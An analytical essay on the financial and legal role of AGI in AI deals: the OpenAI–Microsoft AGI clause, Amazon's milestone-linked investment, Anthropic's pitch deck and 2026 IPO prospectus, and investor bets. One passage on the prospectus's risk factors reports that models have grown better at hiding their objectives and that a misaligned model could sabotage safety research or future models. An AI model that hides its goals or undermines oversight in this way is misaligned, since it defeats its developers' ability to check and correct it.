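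This definition, which people have mocked as a description of intelligence, makes more sense as protection for a creditor. The 2019 terms would have let OpenAI cut Microsoft off before Microsoft had earned anything, while the 2023 terms required OpenAI to first have a system capable of paying its investors in full. The change also made the clause much less likely to take effect. OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029, and Microsoft's access ran only through 2030, which left little time for AGI as the contract defined it to arrive before the licence ended. OpenAI could have argued that a system was able to earn $100 billion before it had done so, but that would have been hard to prove or disprove.

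The AGI clause still caused a dispute between the companies. By mid-2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a more ordinary company and needed Microsoft's support, while Microsoft wanted its access to OpenAI's technology to continue after AGI was reached. eDiscovery Today's *Definition of Artificial General Intelligence Key to OpenAI & Microsoft Rift* (2025) summarizes a Wired report that the dispute had affected an unreleased OpenAI paper about AGI. Researchers who proposed a way to measure progress towards AGI were also supplying evidence for a contract dispute.

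### The expert panel

Under the October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft's licence to models and products would run through 2032 and would include models developed after AGI. AGI would still end Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end with AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first.

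Microsoft supported the restructuring and received about 27% of the new company. The stake was worth roughly $135 billion, much more than the $92 billion target of 2023, and Microsoft's returns were no longer capped. OpenAI got the restructuring it wanted and more freedom to work with other companies. It also promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI apparently won concessions from Microsoft partly by giving up a right it might never have been able to use.

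The panel dealt with a conflict of interest, since OpenAI would save money by declaring AGI early and Microsoft by denying it for as long as possible. But the announcement did not explain who would choose the experts or what standard they would apply. By 2026 a panel would have struggled to decide, because OpenAI could have pointed to its models' results in mathematics, and Microsoft to their weaker results on Epoch AI's test of ordinary work.

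Under one term of the October agreement, Microsoft's models would be subject to compute thresholds if it used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI had declared it. The thresholds, presumably limits on the size of Microsoft's training runs, were set well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time. The drafters seem to have thought that compute was a reasonable warning sign of AGI, which fits the scaling claim, but they may have chosen it only because an auditor can measure it.

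### Why both companies dropped the clause

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft stated jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. Under their April agreement, OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but only up to a fixed total (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison and others concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer had any effect, which is hard to dispute for the payments and the licence.

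The immediate cause of the new deal was OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft worried would break their existing contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Altman and Nadella reportedly negotiated the changes themselves. OpenAI gained the right to sell all its products on any cloud and a limit on its total payments to Microsoft. The companies have not disclosed that limit, so outsiders can't calculate how good the deal was.

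Microsoft no longer had to worry that a panel might end OpenAI's payments to it early, and it stopped paying OpenAI 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models. It also had a strong interest in OpenAI's ability to pay its bills. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion. Giving up some exclusivity could be worthwhile for Microsoft if selling through Amazon made OpenAI more likely to pay that amount. Analysts quoted by Foley also said that the change might calm regulators and that Microsoft was reducing its dependence on OpenAI.

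OpenAI gave up a right that would have let it stop paying about two years early if a panel verified AGI by 2028. Its leaders may have privately expected AGI to come later. They may also have expected it soon but doubted that any panel would agree in time, or thought that access to Amazon's customers was worth more than the savings.

### Amazon's $35 billion

Amazon's investment in OpenAI seemed to make AGI a condition in a new contract. During negotiations, The Information reported that Amazon would invest $15 billion at first and that another $35 billion could depend on OpenAI reaching AGI or going public, citing three people involved who had been in contact with OpenAI executives. When the round closed on 31 March, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) also said the $35 billion depended on a public listing or a technological milestone.

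The public filings don't confirm that the milestone was AGI. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) mentions only "specified milestones" and a public listing. The contract, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), calls the first trigger a "Mandatory Funding Event", but the companies have blacked out the definition and removed some of the conditions OpenAI had to meet before Amazon would pay. The milestone may well have been AGI, or a technical or commercial target that people close to the negotiations loosely called AGI.

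Altman's comment on the day of the announcement doesn't settle the question either. He told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," which GeekWire took as a sign that the Amazon contract had no AGI clause. But Altman was talking about deals that stop at AGI, as parts of Microsoft's did. The reported Amazon milestone would instead have required Amazon to pay when AGI was reached, so his comment and the press reports could both be accurate.

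The contract set out three ways for the $35 billion to reach OpenAI. Amazon could buy some or all of the remaining shares at any time. If OpenAI notified it of a Mandatory Funding Event, Amazon had to buy all of them within five business days. A planned public listing would also require Amazon to buy them all, on a slightly slower schedule. The obligation would end on 31 December 2028, or earlier if the two companies ended a separate agreement to develop products together. Under the larger commercial deal, OpenAI would spend an additional $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years.

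On every route, Amazon would pay the same price as in February, about $687.69 a share, which makes the milestone much less important. If OpenAI had built AGI and its shares were worth $2,000 each, Amazon would have wanted to buy them at $687.69 even if it had no obligation to. The milestone would matter mainly if OpenAI met it while its shares were worth less than $687.69, or if Amazon was short of cash. It protected OpenAI against a reluctant investor, and Amazon could agree to it without believing that AGI would arrive by the end of 2028.

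Amazon does not seem to have needed a trigger. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reports, from a filing of 31 July, that Amazon paid $13.7 billion of the $35 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the remaining $21.3 billion after 30 June. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not explain why it had paid. *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, an article by Zhang (张) on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, cites a Financial Times report that neither condition had been met. The instalments support this, because a Mandatory Funding Event would normally have required Amazon to buy everything at once, whereas the contract let it buy voluntarily in any amount. Amazon almost certainly used its right to buy early, though the blacked-out passages leave some doubt.

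Zhang's article also gives a likely reason for the timing. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Amazon agreed to invest the full amount only after OpenAI had renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April. The investment apparently depended on permission to sell cloud services rather than on AGI. Headlines in February had suggested that $35 billion depended on achieving AGI, but OpenAI received all of it within about five months without anyone having to decide whether AGI had been achieved.

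Less is known about the other two large investors in the round, Nvidia and SoftBank, which each promised $30 billion. IFR (2026) reports that OpenAI committed to buying more Nvidia chips alongside Nvidia's investment, and describes SoftBank's investment simply as a purchase of new shares. Nvidia had earlier planned to invest up to $100 billion, but talks had stalled, and Reuters could not establish whether the $30 billion replaced that plan, according to the news aggregator Particle News. None of these reports mentions an AGI condition for either investor.

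### Pricing and enforcing an AGI clause

A clause about AGI can help two parties reach a deal when they disagree about how soon AGI will arrive. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab owes an investor $10 billion a year for five years, but stops paying once AGI arrives. The investor thinks there is a 5% chance each year that AGI will arrive before the next payment, so it expects to receive about $43 billion of the $50 billion. The lab thinks the chance is 30% a year and expects to pay only about $19 billion. The investor therefore estimates that the clause costs it about $7 billion, while the lab estimates that it saves about $31 billion. The investor can accept the clause in return for a small concession elsewhere, and both will think they have benefited.

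This resembles the position in 2019, when Microsoft's executives thought AGI was a fantasy and OpenAI's founders had organized a company around it. The clause becomes more expensive for the investor as it takes AGI more seriously. Once the two sides' estimates match, the clause only moves money from one to the other, and both can avoid the cost of arguing about it by agreeing on fixed dates and amounts. Microsoft and OpenAI did roughly that in their April 2026 agreement. A company might therefore give up an AGI clause because it takes AGI more seriously, so the end of Microsoft's clause is no evidence that either company had lost faith in AGI.

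The calculation also leaves out what the money would be worth, which is the hardest part to estimate. When a payment stops at AGI, the investor's other assets may have soared or collapsed, and, as OpenAI warned in its term sheet, nobody knows what role money will play. Bankers can estimate the value of a payment that depends on interest rates or the price of oil because markets trade both every day, but they have no similar market for AGI.

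No court has tested an AGI clause in any of these contracts. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury in Musk's case took less than two hours to side with OpenAI, after the defence had argued that he sued too late. The verdict did not depend on what AGI means or whether anyone had built it. The expert panel never ruled on a declaration of AGI, because OpenAI never made one. Over seven years, the clause affected who could sell OpenAI's models, how the company could restructure and how long it would pay Microsoft. These effects all came through negotiation, and neither side had to prove that AGI had been achieved.

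## From pitch deck to prospectus at Anthropic

Outsiders have been able to read two of Anthropic's pitches to investors. One was a slide deck for a private fundraising round, which the news site TechCrunch obtained in 2023. The other was the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026, before it sold shares to the public. Anthropic made much the same basic argument in both, that whoever builds the best models will be hard to beat, but the prospectus was subject to much stricter legal rules.

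### The 2023 deck

The deck's main points appear in Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*, which quotes TechCrunch's report. Anthropic hoped to raise up to $5 billion over two years and enter more than a dozen major industries. It planned a model, tentatively called Claude-Next, that would be ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the time, and expected to spend $1 billion on it over 18 months. It estimated training would take about 10²⁵ calculations. Anthropic wrote that such models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy". It also believed that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

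The claim about catching up was probably the most useful for raising money. An investor who believed it had to choose a lab by about 2025, because the race would be over by 2027.

According to AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023), Anthropic also described the model as a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". The phrase referred to constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers using written principles. This is very different from AI that carries out AI research, which later became central to Anthropic's plans.

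### How the predictions fared

Anthropic never released a model called Claude-Next. The 18 months ended around October 2024, when its best model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Amodei later wrote that this model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, although the billion dollars in the deck may also have covered staff, experiments and other models. Capability has no agreed unit, so nobody can check whether the model was ten times more capable.

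Anthropic was raising money to reach a scale of compute that its main rival, OpenAI, had probably reached already. Epoch AI later estimated that training GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a few weeks before TechCrunch's report, took about as much compute as Anthropic's target, or more.

Anthropic underestimated how much money it would raise. By October 2026 it had raised $141 billion, 28 times the $5 billion in the deck. The prediction about automation is harder to judge because "begin" and "large portions" are vague. Agents have changed programming, but figures for the whole economy still show little sign of AI.

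The prediction that nobody could catch the leaders concerns the years after 2026, so it can't be fully judged yet, but the early evidence is against it. Anthropic itself came from behind. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that it used to be the Pepsi to OpenAI's Coke and is now the Coke, at least for the moment. Anthropic then seems to have lost some ground to OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters, and suggests that competitors' price cuts may be the reason. A company that nobody could catch would have little need to cut prices. The prediction could still come true if one lab's models speed up its research enough to leave the others behind.

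Anthropic's later private forecasts were too low on revenue and apparently too high on margins. In 2025 the company projected revenue growth from $4.7 billion to $70 billion by 2028, The Decoder reported. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was already equivalent to $68 billion a year. The company also expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, to reach 50% in 2025 and as much as 77% by 2028. PitchBook (2026) estimated from data on compute that the margin was about 44% in the second quarter of 2026, though it may define gross margin differently from Anthropic.

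### What the law changes

US fraud law covers private fundraising too. But an investor who sues over a pitch deck under the main federal rule has to prove that the company misled people knowingly or recklessly, so an honest forecast that turns out to be wrong is not fraud.

Buyers in a public offering have a stronger claim. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, they can recover losses if the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, misstated a material fact or left out one needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) are also liable unless they show they investigated with reasonable care.

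Forecasts get less legal protection in an initial public offering than they do once a company is public. In the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, Congress created a "safe harbor" for forward-looking statements, such as revenue projections and product plans. In general, investors can't win a private lawsuit over such a statement if the company attached meaningful warnings, or if they can't prove the company knew it was false. But Congress excluded initial public offerings, so a company going public can't rely on the safe harbor for a prediction of AGI in its prospectus, though it would cover the same prediction made by a public company's chief executive on a call with investors.

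Anthropic still had some protection, because courts have their own rules about forecasts. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. But the opinion can still mislead if the company leaves out facts about its basis. Suppose a lab wrote, "We believe that we will build AGI by 2029." A buyer could sue if the lab's leaders didn't believe this, or perhaps if they had left out internal tests that pointed strongly the other way. The buyer could not sue just because 2029 passed without AGI. Courts also tend to dismiss lawsuits over optimistic forecasts that came with specific warnings about what could go wrong.

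These rules make a prospectus better evidence of facts such as revenue and contracts than a pitch deck or a podcast. It is also somewhat better evidence of beliefs, since lying about a belief can be costly, but the rules encourage lawyers to tone down hopes and add warnings. Companies must also be careful about publicity. Anthropic announced its confidential draft filing on 1 June 2026 under a rule that allows only basic information about an offering, and the notice made no claims about the company's technology.

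### The letter, the business plan and the warnings

Section 11 liability covers the whole filing, but its parts have different purposes. A founders' letter is optional, and founders can use it to set out what they care about. The business section must describe what the company does and how it plans to make money. The "Risk Factors" section must list the main things that make the company's shares a speculative or risky investment. This section tends to be long because leaving out a risk has little legal benefit and could lose the company a lawsuit.

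Anthropic makes very large claims about AI in its filing, including in the founders' letter. It calls AI "one of the most consequential technologies in human history" and expects it to profoundly speed up progress in biology and medicine. It lists cancer, Alzheimer's disease and the major infectious diseases among those AI could cure. It also expects AI to cause more economic disruption than earlier technologies did. In *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, Turner (2026) argues from these passages that the company is asking investors to reject Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI will spread gradually, like electricity. In *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*, Garfinkle (2026) adds that the company promises an "age of miracles", with benefits ranging from shorter queues at government offices to a possible cure for cancer.

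Most of these claims would be hard to challenge in court, because many are opinions or possibilities and few come with a date. Anthropic has already discovered a "molecular machine" with Claude, but it writes only that this "might have the potential" to become a biotechnology tool, "perhaps for gene editing". In the passages quoted by Turner, Garfinkle and Nolan, the company writes about "AI" rather than AGI. This fits Amodei's preference for the term "powerful AI" and avoids promising a milestone that has several competing definitions.

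According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's business plan depends on AI-run research, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. In its 2023 pitch deck, Anthropic told investors that the leaders would soon be impossible to catch. By 2026 it was apparently using similar reasoning to warn that it could fall behind itself.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the risk factors take up about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages. Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern. A misaligned model could undermine the code and safety research that Anthropic now leaves to its models, or introduce weaknesses into later models. The company also warns that its models have become better at hiding their objectives, which may make it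 harder to measure how well aligned they are. It doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover the harm from a catastrophic accident.

Other risks follow from using AI to build AI. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes a warning that a flaw in one version of Claude could pass into the next and compound over several generations. Anthropic adds that it might not notice a sharp acceleration in its own progress until afterwards. These warnings are unusual because they go beyond the risk that a product may not work, which a drug company would also disclose, to the risk that it might succeed too quickly for Anthropic's safety methods to keep up.

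Reporters and AI specialists disagreed about how alarming the filing was. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls its risk factors the wildest in the history of public offerings. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating AI alignment as a fairly ordinary problem. Mills compares the filing with other companies' prospectuses, while Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic and its leaders say elsewhere. The filing's statement that AI "could pose" existential risks is quite mild compared with Amodei's estimate, reported by Nolan, that AI has a 10% to 25% chance of destroying humanity.

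Elon Musk's SpaceX, which Parekh counts as the first of the giant AI offerings, had gone public in June. Mills describes Anthropic as the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes in its risk factors, which implies that SpaceX did not go as far. Anthropic also buys computing from SpaceX. Garfinkle puts the agreement at up to $120.5 billion through 2029 and notes that this is far more than SpaceX had disclosed in its own prospectus. SpaceX's shareholders bear some of the same risk as Anthropic's, because SpaceX will get the money only if Anthropic can keep paying.

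### A safety threshold during the offering

Anthropic disclosed some of its strongest evidence for the weak version of the scaling claim while it was preparing to sell shares. Under its safety policy, extra requirements take effect at "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which the policy defines as AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. As late as August 2026, the company had estimated that the effect was less than a doubling.

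Rijo reports that in its amended filing of 2 November, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" this definition. In a second amendment on 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. On 9 November, Anthropic had published a safety report on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

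An investor could take the announcement as excellent news, because a threshold for dangerous acceleration is also a threshold for very fast product development. Eight days before setting its share price, Anthropic announced that it had passed that threshold. It would be unfair to conclude that Anthropic timed the decision to raise the price, because METR had just reached a similar estimate, and buyers who later lost money could have sued if Anthropic hadn't disclosed the decision.

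The announcement still rests partly on a forecast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, had reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. It also said that recursive self-improvement had not yet arrived and was "not inevitable". Progress may have increased much less than code output, since code is only one part of research.

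### Revenue and losses

Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, but its net losses look enormous. The table combines figures that Rijo and Nolan took from the filings. The first-quarter figures are the first-half figures minus the second-quarter figures.

| Period | Revenue | Operating result | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.4 billion | | |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | −$1.7 billion | |
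| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | +$1.0 billion | |
| January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | −$0.7 billion | −$80.7 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | −$23.3 billion |

The operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business. The net result also includes everything else, and most of the difference comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. In an invented example, an investor lends a company $1 billion through notes that convert into shares worth $1 billion. If the company's value then triples, the notes are worth about $3 billion. A company that carries the notes at their current value must record a loss of about $2 billion, even though it has paid out no cash.

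Anthropic's net loss in the first half of 2026 was so large mainly because investors' estimates of the company's value had risen so much. More than 99% of the loss arose outside its operations. Other shareholders still bear a real cost, because their stakes shrink when noteholders convert their notes into shares worth far more than the money they lent. Mowshowitz says the notes had in effect already converted by the time of the filing, so he ignores the loss when he judges the business.

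The third-quarter operating loss needs a similar adjustment. Anthropic blamed it on short-term compute and $2 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme, according to Rijo. Nolan reports that without those charges and stock-based pay, the adjusted operating margin was 15%, down from 19% in the second quarter. By that measure the business looks profitable, with costs growing faster than sales, but the measure overstates profitability because stock-based pay is a real cost to shareholders.

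### How large the compute commitments are

Reporters' totals for Anthropic's commitments varied widely, mainly because the company left the total blank in its October filing and filled it in a week later. In the meantime, reporters had to add up individual agreements.

| Total | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $567 billion | Forlini, Garfinkle | Planned spending on compute |
| $750 billion | Mills | Computing commitments in the October filing |
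| About $800 billion | Mowshowitz, Parekh | Commitments in the October filing, mostly for compute |
| $895.4 billion | Rijo, from the November amendment | Purchase commitments and leases, including some signed after 30 September |

The last figure is the best to use because it is Anthropic's own and is clearly defined. The lower totals probably left out some leases or equipment, or counted optional spending differently, but the reporters did not explain their sums in enough detail to reconcile the figures exactly. Growth in existing contracts explains only part of the gap. The commitment to Google's cloud, for example, rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between the two filings.

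Anthropic's warnings about these commitments are more conventional than its warnings about human extinction, and may matter more to a shareholder. Mills reports that breaking one agreement could put the company in default on others. It could then have to repay debts early and could lose access to the computers it needs. Anthropic also admits that it has underestimated its need for compute in the past, and in the third quarter it had to buy short-term capacity at high prices. Reserving too little is therefore expensive too, but much less dangerous than owing hundreds of billions of dollars for idle data centres.

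An investor who doubts the scaling claim should worry more about these contracts than about runaway AI, because the payments would still be due if model progress stalled.

### The sale

Anthropic had planned to sell its shares for $70 to $78 each, but strong demand let it charge more, according to *Things to think about as Anthropic stock goes up and/or down* (Ingram, 2026). On 18 November it priced 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The offering totaled $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering ever. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that employees and others had a right to receive. Private investors had valued it at $965 billion in May. The shares began trading on 19 November and closed just above $97, about 17% higher than the offering price.

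The final total was larger because the underwriters used their right to buy another 147 million shares. That brought the public offering to $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion and existing shareholders the rest, according to Anthropic's closing announcement (2026). AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a subsidiary of the chip manufacturer TSMC together bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares in a private sale at the same price, which took the total to $119.5 billion.

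All seven buyers in the private sale make chips or sell computing, so they stand to gain from Anthropic's spending. Their purchases are therefore weaker evidence of belief in AGI, or even in Anthropic's profits, than a pension fund's would be. The registration statement did not cover the private sale, so these buyers don't have the special right to sue that buyers in the public offering have.

Anthropic raised about $118 billion from the sale before fees. It already had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Together, the two sums would cover just under 30% of the $895.4 billion in commitments. The rest has to come from customers, lenders or further sales of shares.

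### AGI or revenue growth

Revenue alone gave buyers a strong reason to pay a high price. According to the filing, customers who had been with Anthropic for a year were spending about nine times as much as before, and about 250 customers had each spent more than $10 million over the previous twelve months. Quarterly growth had slowed to 47% in the third quarter, but at that rate revenue would still grow 4.7-fold in a year. PitchBook's analysts justified the May valuation in ordinary financial terms, calculating that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin of 40% to 50%. That calculation doesn't require AGI, though the revenue is five to seven times the third-quarter rate.

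The filing also describes ordinary business problems. Garfinkle reports that Anthropic spent more than $3 billion on marketing in the first half of 2026 and warned that it had little experience of managing a direct sales force. An investor who expected AGI within two years would presumably not worry much about the sales force. Garfinkle also thinks AI could become a commodity, with many companies selling much the same product.

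The argument that buyers paid for AGI rests partly on the size of the commitments, which are mostly for models that don't exist yet. Anthropic's plan for making those models better than its rivals' depends on AI-run research. Garfinkle calls the offering a "trillion-dollar leap of faith". Buyers also paid more than the original price range just after learning that Anthropic considered itself past its threshold for AI-accelerated research. But the higher price could equally reflect the third-quarter revenue, the shortage of other ways to buy shares in a frontier lab, or general enthusiasm for the largest offering in history.

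Investors who bought the shares because they expected AGI got unusual terms. According to the cover of Anthropic's October filing, a company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake elects most of the board. The directors must also weigh shareholders' profits against the interests of others and the company's public mission. These shareholders face no cap on their returns like the one OpenAI imposed in 2019. But if Anthropic built AGI and its directors decided to restrict its commercial use, ordinary shareholders could do very little to stop them.

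Each explanation is probably true of some buyers, and the two overlap, because even an investor who cares only about revenue in 2030 is paying for future models. The one market reaction Mowshowitz reports suggests near-term sales matter. When news of the third-quarter revenue came out in October, prediction market prices implied that Anthropic's value had fallen by about 4%. He thinks the fall would have been larger if people hadn't already known the company had had a bad few months. Buyers who cared only about AGI would have had less reason to react to one quarter's sales, unless they took slower growth as a sign that Anthropic's models were falling behind.

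## How investors explain and place their bets

Few of the people who bought Anthropic's shares have explained why. Some other large investors in AI have explained their bets in letters, speeches and earnings calls, but they were all trying to persuade their audience. A fund manager wants clients to keep their money invested, and a chief executive wants shareholders to accept heavy spending. Investors' purchases, and how much they borrow to make them, are usually better evidence of what they believe than the reasons they give, although different beliefs can lead to the same purchase.

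### Masayoshi Son

Masayoshi Son, who founded and runs the Japanese investment company SoftBank, talks less about AGI than about artificial superintelligence, or ASI. In October 2024 he predicted AI 10,000 times smarter than people by 2035. He said this would take about $9 trillion of investment, which he called reasonable because he expected ASI to take over at least 5% of the world economy and earn about $4 trillion a year in profit. At that rate the investment would pay for itself in a little over two years. At SoftBank's shareholder meeting in June 2026 he announced a shift towards infrastructure for the "ASI era", centred on OpenAI and the chip designer Arm, according to 财闻's *孙正义豪赌AI！宣布全面转向“ASI时代”基础设施* (2026).

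SoftBank has spent accordingly, putting $64.6 billion into OpenAI by October 2026 for about 13% of the company. According to a self-published Chinese column, *孙正义人生最后一场豪赌，OpenAI能让他再封神吗？* (小账本大生活, 2026), that is 4.5 times what SoftBank invested in the office-rental company WeWork. To help pay for the investment, SoftBank sold its Nvidia shares for $5.83 billion in October 2025 (Son later said he had sold them in tears) and took out a $40 billion bridge loan in March 2026.

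Borrowing on this scale is stronger evidence of belief than a speech, so Son very probably means what he says. It is less clear that AGI explains the size of the bet, since he also invested enormous sums in WeWork, which had nothing to do with AGI. In Tokyo on 18 November 2026, according to the same column, he said that people who call AI a bubble are missing the point, and regretted that SoftBank had lacked the money to keep investing after the dot-com crash. That reasoning would support investing during any technology boom that later turns out to matter.

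### The Situational Awareness fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner based his portfolio directly on his AGI forecast. His hedge fund, which shares its name with his 2024 essay, had grown to $1.5 billion by the time Goldman published *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (2025). CNBC's Hugh Son reported in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (2026) that the fund had about $45 billion in assets in early July 2026.

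Most of that growth came from what people on Wall Street call the "Leopold trade". *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes The New Yorker's description of the trade as buying shares in companies that supply data centres and betting against software companies that AI might replace. The first half of the trade makes money if spending on data centres rises faster than the market expects, whether or not AGI arrives. In 2024, Aschenbrenner correctly predicted that people who believed in AGI would spend enormous sums. His profits are good evidence for that prediction but weaker evidence for his forecast of AGI.

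The fund had also borrowed heavily, reportedly up to 400%. If that means it held four dollars of shares for each dollar of its own money, a 17% fall in the shares would cost the fund about two-thirds of that money, and a 25% fall would cost it everything. Chip stocks dropped sharply in July, and the fund's banks demanded more cash. Aschenbrenner sold most or all of the public shares to a larger hedge fund, Citadel, at a discount. The Next Web's *The man who wrote the AI-boom bible just got margin-called* reported that he kept a stake in Anthropic worth roughly $5 billion. CNBC put the fund's remaining assets at around $10 billion.

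The fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year at the end of September. Varun reports a gain of 439% in the first half, which turned each dollar into $5.39, and the 65% loss then reduced that to about $1.89. A client who joined at the end of June simply lost 65%. According to 虎嗅网's *SALP Letter 5与冯骥长文同周发布* (2026), the finance professor Aswath Damodaran blamed the size of the positions that Aschenbrenner's conviction led him to take, not the bet on AI itself. An investor who strongly believes in AGI may be tempted to borrow too much, and may have to repay the loan long before anyone learns whether the belief was true.

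On 24 November Aschenbrenner sent his investors a letter of more than 160 pages, which soon leaked. He now expects "full-on superintelligence" in 2028 (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*). He argues the weak version of the scaling claim, in which AI speeds up AI research. *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026) reports that he relies partly on METR's study of Anthropic, and that his fund's model projects about three years' worth of progress in 2027, measured at the 2024 pace, with a range of two to six years. According to *“AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (凤凰网, 2026), he expects Claude to automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by that November, but concedes that he assumed the curve behind those dates rather than fitting it to data.

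The most checkable forecast is Aschenbrenner's, that OpenAI and Anthropic together will be bringing in revenue of more than $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. One route he gives is 50,000 business customers that each spend about $20 million a year on Claude. Anthropic's filing listed about 250 customers that had spent more than $10 million in the previous twelve months, so this route would require 200 times as many large customers within about a year, each spending about twice that minimum. The other route is for AI to take a share of the world's roughly $30 trillion in white-collar pay. A trillion dollars would be only about 3% of that, but companies would have to change how they work very quickly. Professional investors mostly expect Anthropic's annual revenue to reach $120 billion to $200 billion by then, 凤凰网 reports.

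His portfolio fits the letter fairly well. He bought into Anthropic in early 2025, and the investment has since grown about 14.8-fold. He has also backed memory-chip makers (SK Hynix, Kioxia and SanDisk), the power company Bloom Energy and the cloud company Fluidstack. He expects Nvidia to lose its advantage over other chip designers, so an investor can believe superintelligence is imminent without owning the best-known AI stock. After Anthropic's listing, about 70% of the fund was in public shares and 30% in private companies, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*.

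An earlier filing put the fund's holdings at $1.58 billion on 30 September, which seemed to show a retreat. Beren (2026), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter*, warns that this may mislead, because such filings leave out private stakes and most shares listed abroad. This one therefore excluded Anthropic, which had not yet gone public, and SK Hynix's shares in Korea.

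Aschenbrenner was writing his letter to clients who had just lost 65%, and they are more likely to stay if they expect superintelligence in two years. He also has unusually close ties to Anthropic, because his wife is Amodei's chief of staff. His actions since July have been more cautious than his forecasts. He has stopped borrowing, suspended bets against other companies and begun looking for a chief risk officer. Such caution is sensible if he thinks he might be wrong about 2028, and he promised investors "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never".

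### Investors who count revenue

Other investors start from sales. In June 2024 David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, published "AI's $600B Question", an update of an essay from the year before. He took Nvidia's expected yearly sales of data-centre chips, about $150 billion, and doubled them because chips are roughly half the cost of a data centre. He doubled the result again because companies that sell AI services need a gross margin of about 50%. By this calculation, AI would have to bring in $600 billion a year to justify the spending. He estimated that actual AI revenue fell about $500 billion short.

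The target has since risen to about $820 billion a year, using the same method and Nvidia's data-centre sales of about $51 billion in the three months to October 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion by July 2026. Other companies also earn money from AI, such as Meta through better-targeted advertising, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but still very large.

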